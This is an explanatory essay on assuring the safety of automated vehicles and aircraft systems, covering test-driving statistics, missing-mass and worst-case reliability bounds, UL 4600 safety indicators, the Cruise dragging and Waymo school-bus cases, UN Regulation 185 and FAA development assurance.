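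Butler and Finelli also asked whether repeated testing and repair might reach the target failure rate faster. In an older experiment, the chance that a program failed on a given input had dropped from 98% after one repair to 0.08% after six. They extended that trend down to the target and found that the program would need 23 repairs, and that finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years.

Systems that rarely have to act are an exception. If a program receives one input a day and testers can test an input in a tenth of a second, reaching the same target takes about 1.3 years. An emergency shutdown system might come close to this input rate, but a flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second. Testers also have to decide whether each output is correct, which may take longer than producing it.

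### Ten ways to drive less

Most car functions have weaker targets than airliners, so cutting the distance by 90% could make an impossible test feasible. Betschinske and colleagues rated ten ways of cutting it. The table gives two of their four ratings, which they describe as subjective. A positive validity rating means the method is unlikely to make the result misleading, and a positive readiness rating means a developer could use it today.

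| Method | Validity | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the harm limit into a limit on hazardous behaviour | Neutral to positive | Positive |
| Split the behaviour into a trigger and a wrong reaction | Neutral to positive | Neutral to positive |
| Test redundant channels separately | Neutral | Positive |
| Accept lower confidence | Negative | Positive |
| Check the evidence continuously (sequential testing) | Neutral | Positive |
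| Use earlier knowledge (Bayesian statistics) | Negative to positive | Negative to positive |
| Drive on especially demanding routes | Negative | Negative |
| Extrapolate from near-failures | Negative to positive | Neutral |
| Replay recorded drives | Neutral | Negative |
| Test selected scenarios | Neutral | Neutral |

Testers can split a rare failure into stages when a more frequent event precedes it. For example, an emergency braking system may often predict a collision wrongly but seldom brake as a result, because a later check stops it. Testers can quickly measure how often the system makes false predictions, but they still have to estimate how often those predictions lead to braking. If they use recordings from an earlier model, they must also show that the new model makes similar false predictions.

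Redundancy would reduce the testing needed even more if components failed independently, but they seldom do. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one object in 1,000. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same object only one time in a million, and testers could examine each sensor with a few thousand objects instead of testing the combination with about three million. Littlewood and Strigini point to experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. The programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everybody.

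Changing the statistical method has limited benefit. Sequential testing lets the developer check results as they arrive and stop early. But at 99% confidence, a sequential test can be shorter than the shortest fixed test only if the developer accepts a roughly 92% or higher chance of rejecting a system that is good enough. The main benefit is that the developer need not start over after one failure.

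In a Bayesian analysis, the developer states a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with test results. A prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives the ordinary stopping rule. Another standard choice, Jeffreys' prior, puts more weight on very low rates. In the braking example, that choice alone would cut the test from 150,000 hours to about 96,000. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the equal-likelihood prior until there is an accepted way to turn experience with older cars into a prior.

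Testing on demanding routes produces failures faster, but the tester then has to calculate how much less often they would occur on normal roads. Statisticians have methods for this correction, but Betschinske and colleagues found nobody who had applied them to road tests.

They see more promise in near-failures. Testers measure how close the car came to a collision, for instance its shortest distance to another vehicle, and fit a curve that predicts how often the distance reaches zero. Earlier researchers used this method to estimate collision rates from much less driving, and their estimates were in line with traffic statistics but depended heavily on the measure they chose. The method also works only when near-failures precede failures. If a detector stops the car comfortably for every ordinary pedestrian but never for one in reflective strips, testers have no near-failures to fit. Littlewood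 and Strigini describe software in general as prone to such sudden jumps from working well to failing.

Replaying recorded drives is already common when only the software changes. If the camera or its mounting position changes, the old recordings no longer show what the camera would record. One company announced in 2021 that it could convert them, but published no details.

That leaves scenario tests, which have no direct conversion into miles and no agreed threshold for sufficient coverage. A developer also needs data from real traffic to show that a set of scenarios covers it. Betschinske and colleagues therefore expect some road testing to remain even if researchers solve the other problems.

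### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

Engineers can also use road data to estimate how much a list of failures still lacks. Suppose a test fleet records 1,000 emergency manoeuvres, and the engineers sort them by cause. Low sun is the cause dozens of times, while sixty other causes occur exactly once each. How likely is the next manoeuvre to have a cause that nobody has recorded?

Pick any of the 1,000 events and imagine that it had come last. It would have been a surprise only if its cause appears nowhere else in the record. This is true of 60 events in 1,000, so the chance of a surprise next time is about 6%. In general, with $n$ events and $n_1$ types seen exactly once, the estimate is

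$n_1 / n$

This is the Good-Turing estimator, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. It estimates the missing mass, the term *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) uses for the combined probability of all types that have not yet appeared. Ecologists use the estimator for undiscovered species, and Böhme applied it to software testing in *STADS* (2018).

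Capture-recapture, which the SMIRK team used on its requirements, estimates how many problems remain, while Good-Turing estimates how often one of them will occur. The 6% could come from a single common cause that the fleet missed by bad luck or from thousands of rare ones, and some of them may be harmless. The figure also depends on how the engineers sort the causes. If they file reflective strips under "pedestrian at night", the estimate leaves out a cause that should have counted as new.

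According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), if no test has exposed an error, the Good-Turing estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the next test will, because a first error would be something new. In the example, if none of the 1,000 manoeuvres injured anyone, the chance that the next one does is at most about 6%. The stopping rule gives a bound of 0.3% from the same data, at 95% confidence, so Good-Turing is better suited to judging whether a hazard log or a scenario collection is nearly complete.

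### A worst case for a known number of faults

*A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) gives a bound for systems that developers repair as they find faults. One can calculate it from an estimate of the number of faults at the start, without knowing what they are.

The idea is that a fault can't be both frequent and well hidden. Suppose it causes failures at a rate $\lambda$, and the developer removes it the first time it shows. The chance that it is still there after $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$, so its expected contribution to the failure rate is $\lambda e^{-\lambda t}$. A very frequent fault is almost certainly gone by then, and a very rare one hardly matters. The worst fault lies in between, at $\lambda = 1/t$, where the contribution is $1/(e \cdot t)$. With $N$ faults, the expected failure rate is at most

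$N / (e \cdot t)$

Ten faults and 150,000 hours of use give an average of at most $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$ failures per hour, slightly above the limit in the braking example. A single system may fail more often than this average. A fault at the worst-case rate has a 37% chance of remaining after the 150,000 hours, and if it does, its failure rate is $e$ times the bound for one fault.

*Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) extended the theory to programs that may have no faults. If a small program has a 90% chance of being perfect, then after a failure-free test it has at least a 90% chance of surviving a further period 100 times as long as the test. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer without an opinion puts that chance at 1%. The test is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the belief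 that the program is probably perfect, which somebody has to justify.

$N$ needs justification as well, and capture-recapture cannot fully supply it, because it misses faults that no reviewer could have recognised.

### The heavy tail

Repairing failures as they appear works well if most of the risk comes from a few causes. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Philip Koopman argues that surprises on the road may instead have a heavy tail, with very many rare types together making up a substantial share of them. If so, he says, test driving and fixing each failure that appears may never make a car acceptably safe.

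Two hypothetical cars each meet a dangerous surprise once in 1,000 hours on average. The first has ten kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 10,000 hours, and the second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 million hours. After 150,000 hours, the first car's developer has very probably seen all ten kinds and can fix them. The second car's developer has seen about 150 surprises, nearly all different, and fixing them all lowers the risk by about 0.15%.

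The stopping rule withstands this objection because the second car would fail the test. Good-Turing does too, provided that the developers hold back their repairs until the count is over. Its estimate would then be nearly 100% for the second car and nearly zero for the first. If they repaired each fault at once, every cause would appear only once in both records. The Bishop-Bloomfield bound is still true but useless. For the second car it is about one failure every four hours, roughly 250 times the actual rate, and in practice nobody would know that $N$ was 100,000.

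There is some evidence that the tail is heavy for ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of running. Bishop and Bloomfield's *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* starts from earlier findings that the failure rates of faults follow a log-normal distribution, which spreads them over many orders of magnitude. For driving, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) found long tails in how human and automated drivers behave, in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*. This makes a long tail of failure types more plausible but doesn't establish one.

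A heavy tail also makes a small test fleet look safer than it is. Squair (2018), in *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash*, summarises Koopman's point that the rare events become visible once a company puts many times more cars on the road. Koopman proposes containment, in which the car recognises that it has met something unfamiliar and stays safe anyway. More recently, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman has put some hope in remote assistance, but warns that companies need to get serious about how well it works.

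### Which assumptions can the data check?

These methods all depend on a stable operational profile, a system that does not change, and failures that somebody notices.

Developers can partly check the profile by comparing fleet records of how much of the test took place at night or in rain with later records of customers' driving. But the comparison covers only what the cars record, and few records will include what each pedestrian was wearing. A validation target does not help by itself. *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (Madala, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues, 2022) criticizes such targets for setting no minimum for the scenarios that the hours must include. Without such a minimum, a developer could collect 150,000 hours on dry highways.

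A mismatch between testing and later use can raise the bound substantially. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, considers a tiny program with two branches of equal length. The worst-case bound rises 17-fold if 99% of the tests run through one branch and users later divide evenly between the two, but it does not rise if the tests divide evenly and the users don't. Testers who are unsure about future use therefore do better to spread their tests over the rare cases too, although they can then no longer read the failure rate directly from the failure count. Bishop and Povyakalo, in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, show how to correct the bound when the test and operational profiles differ.

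It is easy to check from the version history whether the system has changed, but much harder to establish how a change affected the failure rate. Read strictly, the stopping rule restarts the count of failure-free time after every update, including the retraining of a neural network. Bishop and Bloomfield allow for repairs but assume that each one works and does no damage. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can make a system worse by any amount, and that the only way to be confident in a repair seems to be another long run without a failure caused by it.

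The Poisson model is hard to check after a test with no failures. If failures came in clusters, for instance on the first snowy day of the year, the gaps between them would show it, but a test with no failures has no gaps to examine.

A developer also can't tell from the failure count whether testers noticed every failure. If they notice only half of the wrong brakings, 150,000 hours with none reported support a limit of $4 \times 10^{-5}$ per hour, twice the intended one. In the Bishop-Bloomfield bound, a fault that causes $d$ failures before somebody corrects it counts $d$ times. Developers can address this with a second source of evidence. Reviewers could watch a random sample of the recordings, or compare the drivers' reports with the onboard recorder and use capture-recapture to estimate how many events both missed.

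## UL 4600 and the duty to learn from the field

Like clause 13 of ISO 21448, UL 4600 requires developers to keep learning from their cars after release. It goes further by requiring the safety case to include measurements from the road.

### A list of topics without a pass mark

UL 4600 applies to products that operate without human supervision, such as driverless cars, mining machines and small drones. It would not cover SMIRK, which relies on a driver, but it would cover the same pedestrian detector in a driverless taxi. The standard's main author was Philip Koopman, the critic of ISO 21448.

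UL, the American safety organisation that publishes UL 4600, describes the standard as a set of topics that a safety case must address, including risk analysis, testing, data integrity and the car's interaction with people outside it. The standard sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk, so the developer has to choose the acceptance criterion. An assessor can object that a safety case omits a topic or supports a claim badly, but cannot cite a limit in UL 4600 that the car exceeds.

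The third and current edition of UL 4600 came out in March 2023 and added autonomous trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The American National Standards Institute's web store still lists UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) as the most recent edition.

According to Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, the standard's core chapters consist of numbered clauses, each with "prompts" that name things the safety case should deal with. The prompts range from mandatory to recommended, and some describe pitfalls. For example, one clause requires developers to reduce the risks of software updates, and a prompt under it requires them to consider whether an update also calls for new safety measurements, even if they had never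 thought of that themselves.

The prompts cannot cover everything. In its scope note, the first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), called the lists extensive for light road vehicles but said that nobody had tried to make them so for other applications. Even for ordinary cars, working through every prompt helps a developer avoid mistakes that others have made, but does not protect against new ones. Of the four substitutes for a complete list, the prompts support the argument from rigour of process.

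UL 4600 uses field feedback to address failures missing from the initial list. Developers must include safety performance indicators (SPIs) in the safety case, record when an indicator crosses its threshold, and use those records to improve the product. They must also use other field data to improve the indicators themselves.

### One indicator for the pedestrian detector

An SPI is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. Suppose a company puts the SMIRK detector into driverless taxis. One claim in its safety case is that the detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, which was the SMIRK team's target. The rest of this example is invented.

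Each month, reviewers take 1,000 night-time encounters in which the radar reported a pedestrian. They choose one picture at random from each encounter, because neighbouring pictures tend to fail together, and count the pictures in which the detector missed the person. A detector exactly at the limit would miss 70 on average, but the count would vary by chance with a standard deviation of

$\sqrt{1000 \times 0.07 \times 0.93} \approx 8$

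If the company set the threshold at 70 misses, a detector at the limit would breach it about every other month. The company therefore counts 84 or more misses as a breach. A detector at the limit then has about a 5% chance of a breach in any month, while one that misses 10% of pedestrians has about a 96% chance.

The count stays near 50 for several months, then rises to 92 in November. The reviewers sort all 1,000 pictures by clothing, weather and distance, and find that the detector missed 45 of the 50 people in reflective strips but only 47 of the other 950. They need both numbers for the diagnosis, because finding strips in half of the missed pictures would have meant little if nearly everybody had worn them that month.

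The hazard log already lists failure to brake for a pedestrian. The engineers reopen that hazard, raise its estimated risk and add an entry for people in reflective clothing. Ratiu and colleagues list ways to restrict the taxis until a repair is ready, from lowering their speed to keeping them out of certain areas to grounding the fleet. The engineers then add pictures of reflective clothing to the training data, retrain the network and repeat the old tests, since retraining may have made the detector worse at something else.

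Finally, they revise the safety case by adding a separate claim about people in reflective clothing, with its own evidence and indicator, because the original indicator revealed the problem partly by luck. If only 5 of the 1,000 pedestrians had worn strips and the detector had missed all five, the count would have risen from about 50 to about 55, and the original claim would still have been true despite the danger to road workers.

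Ratiu and colleagues point out that while a breach means the claim is false, a claim may also be false without any breach. In this example, a pedestrian whom both the radar and the camera missed would never enter the sample.

### Leading and lagging indicators

A count of pedestrians hit by the taxis is a lagging indicator, because it rises only after the harm. The monthly count of missed pictures is a leading indicator, because a rise in misses may come before a collision, even though a single miss rarely hurts anyone. Ratiu and colleagues give unexpected activations of a fail-safe as another example of a leading indicator. For SMIRK, this could be the number of pictures the safety cage rejects.

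UL 4600 does not allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone. But a leading indicator is useful only if it predicts harm, so the standard highly recommends comparing its predictions with the accidents that follow. For example, if pedestrian collisions doubled while the number of missed pictures stayed flat, that number would be a poor predictor of collisions.

### Two attempts to make the reasoning explicit

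Ratiu and colleagues, some of whom work for Volkswagen group companies, wrote out the argument that UL 4600 leaves implicit. Its top claim is that indicators keep the safety case valid throughout the product's life. This claim depends on three others: that the developer has chosen enough of the right indicators, that it collects and analyses breaches in time, and that its response to them works.

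Ratiu and colleagues then listed eleven defeaters. One is that no set of indicators can be sufficient for a complex system in an open world. Another is that even a good warning may leave too little time to act. They propose "meta-SPIs", which measure whether the indicators are working, instead of trying to refute the defeaters in advance. One meta-SPI detects accidents that happened without any earlier breach lower down in the safety case. Another detects a second breach of an indicator before the analysis of the first is finished, a sign that the safety team can't keep up. A third detects breaches that continue after a repair.

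This seems a sensible way to detect a failing feedback process, but it usually detects the failure late. The first of these meta-SPIs provides no information until an accident has happened. Ratiu and colleagues call the pattern initial work and have not yet validated the meta-SPIs.

An indicator also does not show how much the risk has changed. To address this, Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, use methods from aviation. They add an exposure to the measurement and threshold, such as "at most two failures in ten taxi operations", and link each indicator to a diagram of how an accident could develop and which safety measures are meant to stop it.

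Their example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway, using a neural network to estimate its position from camera images. If the estimate goes wrong, a safety mechanism should disconnect the network. In 32 hypothetical flight tests, the mechanism works 24 times, or 75% of the time. Then, to speed up traffic, the operators let the aircraft stray further before the network disconnects. Judged by the original requirement, the mechanism now fails 4 times in 10 operations. Combining tests and operation gives

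$(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) \approx 71\%$

The four failures also suggest that something obscures the runway markings more often than expected. With both updates, the estimated chance of running off the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, which is 1.5 times the approved risk but in the same risk-matrix category. If the operators also tolerate larger steering errors and delay emergency braking, the estimate reaches 24 in 100,000. That is 15 times the approved risk and outside the approved category, even if no aircraft has left the runway yet.

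Denney and Pai call this gradual loosening "practical drift". It could easily happen with driverless taxis if a company relaxed several precautions to shorten trips and saw no accidents. A ratio such as 1.5 gives an earlier warning than a risk matrix.

Small samples make such warnings unreliable, though. A mechanism that still worked 75% of the time would have about a 47% chance of exceeding the limit of two failures in ten. The calculation also covers only accidents in the diagram, so in the formula $R = r_1 + \dots + r_n + u$, it updates the $r$ terms but not $u$.

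### Cruise: the safety manoeuvre that dragged a pedestrian

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman crossing against the signal in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reports that the taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

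The pull-over was a safety measure, meant to get the car out of traffic after a collision. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose whether to pull over or stay put based on the type of collision. The software classified this collision as a side impact, and its design did not respond correctly to a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. An analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, summarised in Carrier Management (2024), found that the software also failed to detect the pedestrian's location and was wrong about the car's own location.

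Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so Koopman treats the problem as a functional insufficiency, the subject of ISO 21448. He also finds earlier gaps. The software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that could lead to a collision, but it did not account for that possibility, and it lost track of her after the Nissan hit her. If the taxi had braked as soon as she entered its lane, it would not have hit her.

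Some Cruise staff called tracking a pedestrian through such an impact an "insane hypothetical". Koopman answers that developers' opinions of what is reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. The later paper *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) adds that the car could have waited for a remote worker's confirmation before moving. Remote workers connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over by then.

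More test driving might not have revealed the fault. After three weeks of searching old driving data and running simulations, Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles. At those rates, the chance of encountering the fault in five million miles is between 5% and 39%.

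A leading indicator for the choice between stopping and pulling over after hitting somebody would also have had little to measure. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the national road safety regulator's summary of its closed investigation, covers 2,759 Cruise reports on pedestrian avoidance and behaviour after collisions. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian, but only five involved a collision, so the indicator would have had five events at most.

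Cruise also reported the accident badly. An investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which the company later filed (Cruise, 2024), found that more than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before Cruise met officials on 3 October. In those meetings, staff played or tried to play the full video and waited for questions. In three of them, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging. Koopman notes that the one-day and ten-day written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. It first appeared in the 30-day report, on 2 November.

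Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead, and NHTSA received the full video within hours of its meeting. But the firm was working for Cruise and General Motors, and Koopman advises readers to assume that its report shows Cruise in the best possible light. For a regulator trying to learn from the accident, Cruise's intention matters less than the omission of the dragging, which left reports of a taxi that braked for a woman whom someone else had thrown into its path.

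California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise paused its driverless fleet two days later and then recalled the software of 950 cars. The company said that with the new software, the taxi would have stayed where it was. The recall dealt with behaviour after a collision and did not address the late braking or the lost tracking. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had ceased operations.

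### Waymo: the school buses

Waymo's taxis repeatedly drove past stopped school buses, and none of the reported violations caused a collision. These violations gave Waymo a frequent and mostly harmless sign that something was wrong, which Cruise had lacked.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of the cause. Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what others on the road would do. With the new predictions, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way, and drove on while the bus still had its stop arm out. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the release, so an analysis of the feature or the prediction change alone could easily have missed the danger.

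The next steps closely followed the process in UL 4600. Field monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September. In October, engineers investigated a rise in the rate of these events and found the cause. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule, and by 17 November, eight weeks after the first event, all affected cars had it. In December, Waymo filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault.

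Regulators learned of the problem from the media. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) for this case gives "Media Reports" as the reason for opening an investigation on 17 October and shows no reports from the manufacturer. The agency had seen one report about a taxi in Atlanta, but it considered earlier incidents highly likely because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

Waymo kept driving near schools while it worked on the fault. The school district in Austin, Texas, asked it to stop at pick-up and drop-off times, but Waymo refused, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed that after the November update its cars handled these situations better than human drivers.

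Waymo has been more cautious with other faults. When its software let cars drive into standing water on faster roads, the company tightened its weather limits while it developed a repair, according to a recall notice from NHTSA (2026). It also restricted freeway driving after cars entered closed construction zones, according to another NHTSA notice. Avoiding a few streets around schools for an hour or two a day looks like a smaller restriction than those.

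The violations continued after the recall. The Austin district had counted 24 by mid-January 2026, according to Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026). One of them, on 12 January, had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigators, reports that an empty Waymo taxi stopped for the bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the taxi drove past the extended stop arms.

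After the Cruise accident, Koopman had recommended that a car wait for remote help before moving. In this case the car did wait, but the person who answered gave it the wrong help. The November update could have worked as intended and still not prevented this violation, because it corrected the rule about blocking buses and not that person's judgement. A hazard-log entry therefore needs to stay open when engineers have dealt with only one of the hazard's causes.

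Five other vehicles passed the same bus, which somewhat supports Waymo's comparison with human drivers. But a favourable comparison does little to justify leaving a known danger in place when a company can remove it at modest cost.

Another taxi passed a bus in Austin on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency acted because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. Ratiu and colleagues' third meta-SPI is meant to detect this situation. Such an indicator would have shown a breach by January, ten months before the new inquiry.

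*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and not every event leads to a citation. The first known one, in September 2025, did not. Data on how often Waymo's taxis drive past the stopped school buses they encounter would be much better evidence.

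### What the two cases say about field feedback

Indicators cover only claims that somebody wrote down, and Ratiu and colleagues note that a safety case is too large for developers to attach an indicator to every claim. Broad measurements can partly make up for this. The Cruise taxi stopped dragging the woman because it detected unusual wheel slip, although it did not recognise that a person was causing it. A fleet-wide rule to investigate every unexplained wheel slip, hard stop or traffic citation might catch hazards that nobody has listed, but it would also produce many false alarms that somebody would have to review.

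An operator may also learn of a fault only after it has hurt someone. A fleet that drives two million miles a week would run somebody over because of a fault like Cruise's once every 5 to 50 weeks, so a large operator would learn of the fault fairly quickly. If the repair then took eight weeks, as Waymo's did, the fleet would drive another 16 million miles in the meantime and, at the higher of Cruise's two rates, have 1.6 more such collisions on average. Restricting the fleet at once is the main way to avoid them, but it's also the step that costs the company most.

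The third difficulty is that the operator usually holds the evidence. When one of Waymo's cars struck a child near a school in January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day (NHTSA, 2026). Cruise left the worst part of its accident out of two reports, and a regulator could not have known from the first report alone that anything was missing. In Austin, outsiders could check because the school buses carried their own cameras. Few other road users carry cameras, and a near-miss with a pedestrian may leave no record outside the taxi.

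### Reporting duties in the UN regulation

A new United Nations regulation, Regulation 185, would make some of this reporting compulsory. The UN's vehicle forum voted for it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), but it is not yet in force. It will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months, according to a United Nations (2026) treaty notice dated 30 July. It therefore cannot take effect before about the end of January 2027, much later than the "roughly one month" that UN News (2026) gave after the vote.

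Manufacturers will need a safety case and a safety management system, which is an organised process for handling risk throughout the vehicle's life. They will also have to fit a recorder that keeps safety-relevant data available for oversight. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* notes that manufacturers must monitor and report how their vehicles perform after release. These duties resemble aviation's system of continued airworthiness.

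GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists draft guidance from May 2026 with templates for in-service reports and thresholds for "critical occurrences". The same site's *ADS* (2026) summarises a European Commission proposal that connects the monitoring and reporting of such occurrences with analysis and system updates. If an authority sets the thresholds, a company has less freedom to decide that an event is too minor to report. Investigators can also compare the company's report with data from the recorder.

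Neither measure helps much if a dangerous event fits none of the template's categories or if the car did not record it. The manufacturer still writes the report, and an authority that had read only Cruise's first account would have needed a reason to ask for the recording.

The regulation would not have covered either fleet in any case, because it belongs to a 1958 treaty on the mutual recognition of vehicle approvals, which the United States never joined. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a parallel proposal for a global technical regulation with similar duties to monitor and report. That proposal is also meant for countries outside the treaty, but the United States would have to put it into its own rules before it could bind Waymo.

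## Aviation: assurance levels, containment and continued airworthiness

Engineers who follow ISO 21448 search for conditions that might set off a dangerous mistake. Aircraft engineers instead start by asking what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed. The answer determines how much protection the function needs and how carefully they must develop it. They can't list every cause of failure either, but much of their argument does not depend on a complete list.

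### From the effect down to the cause

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular for airliner manufacturers, describes the method, which begins with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers take each function of the aircraft and ask how it could go wrong and with what effect.

An aircraft's horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, tilts to push the nose up or down. The system that tilts it can fail by not moving it when it should, moving it when it shouldn't, or moving it by the wrong amount. The list is the same whether the cause is a broken wire, a bird strike or a programming mistake. The FAA gives the example of a system that warns pilots of sudden changes in the wind. Its software may be complicated, but it can fail only by giving false alerts, misleading information or no warning.

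The SMIRK team arrived at its two hazards by similar reasoning, which works best for one function at a time. According to the circular, several minor failures can together amount to a hazardous one, and completing the list of effects depends on experienced engineering judgement.

The engineers then put each effect, which the FAA calls a failure condition, into a severity class. The class limits how often the condition may occur:

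| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | $10^{-3}$ |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | $10^{-5}$ |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few people seriously hurt or killed | $10^{-7}$ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | $10^{-9}$ |

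These limits are approximate. For hazardous and catastrophic conditions, the FAA may accept a calculated result up to three times the limit.

A further rule, with no probability threshold, is that no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition. Engineers must assume that any one part will fail during a flight, however reliable it is.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The circular's historical appendix traces the figure of $10^{-9}$ to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. Adding up every hazard to check the total was impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

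$10^{-6} \times 0.1 / 100 = 10^{-9}$ per flight hour

The objective therefore relies on a guess about the length of the hazard list. If an aircraft has 300 such conditions, each can meet its limit while the total risk is three times what the regulators intended. In the formula $R = r_1 + \dots + r_n + u$, the objective limits each catastrophic $r$, but their sum is limited only by the assumption that there are 100 of them. Nobody calculates the risk of a condition that isn't on the list.

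The FAA says the $10^{-9}$ figure is not an accident-rate goal, and keeps it because aircraft designed to it have had an acceptable safety record. It also says a calculated result below that figure is not enough if experience indicates that the failure condition can occur. This precaution is sensible because nobody can confirm such a low rate by testing.

Manufacturers calculate how often a system will fail from the failure rates of its parts. Suppose a valve sticks once in a million hours, and its backup has an unnoticed fault one-thousandth of the time. If the two faults are independent, the aircraft loses both once in a billion hours. But if the same contaminated fluid can disable both, the backup gives much less protection than the calculation assumes.

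### Why software errors have no failure rate

Engineers can use records of similar bearings to estimate when a bearing will wear out. A programming mistake, by contrast, is in every copy of the program from the start and causes harm whenever certain inputs trigger it. The FAA calls such a mistake an error rather than a failure, although it may cause a failure.

Software can have a failure rate in Littlewood and Strigini's sense, because inputs that expose a mistake arrive with some frequency. But nobody can measure a rate as low as $10^{-9}$, so engineers leave programming mistakes out of the probability calculation and rely on development assurance instead. The FAA defines this as planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the requirements, design and implementation.

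The industry standards are ARP4754B for developing the aircraft and its systems, ARP4761A for safety assessment methods, and DO-178C for software. The worst effect an error could have determines the development assurance level. Level A is for software that could contribute to a catastrophic condition, B to a hazardous one, C to a major one and D to a minor one, while level E is for software with no safety effect. Level A requires far more than level D. Developers must trace every requirement to the code and back, have independent people check much of the work, and show that the tests exercised the program's whole structure.

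This substitution assumes that a demanding process leaves few enough errors. Nobody has derived a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ from the level A requirements. As Littlewood and Strigini argued, a few successful projects are weak evidence about the next one. The good service record of airliners is better evidence, but it supports new software only as far as that software resembles software already in service.

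Developers also need the right requirements, because tests check the program against the requirements as written. The FAA expects manufacturers to validate that the requirements are complete and correct, which again raises the problem of an incomplete list of failures.

Finally, both protections depend on the severity class being right. If engineers underestimate the effect of a failure early in the analysis, they develop the software less rigorously and may also exempt the system from the single-failure rule.

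### Limiting a failure whatever its cause

According to the circular, engineers can't examine every way the parts of a modern microchip might fail. One remedy is to assume that any failure of the unit has the effect they are worried about, and to design the rest of the aircraft to survive it. The design then covers unlisted failures as well as listed ones, because the engineers need to know only that the unit can fail.

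Suppose the stabilizer system reads the angle between the wing and the oncoming air from two sensors. If they disagree by more than a few degrees, a monitor stops the system and alerts the pilots. It works equally well whether the disagreement comes from a bent sensor, a wiring fault or a cause nobody has thought of. If ice makes both sensors wrong in the same way, the monitor won't detect the error, but a limit on how far the system may move the stabilizer can still leave the pilots able to control the aircraft. The FAA says that a single technique of this kind is seldom adequate.

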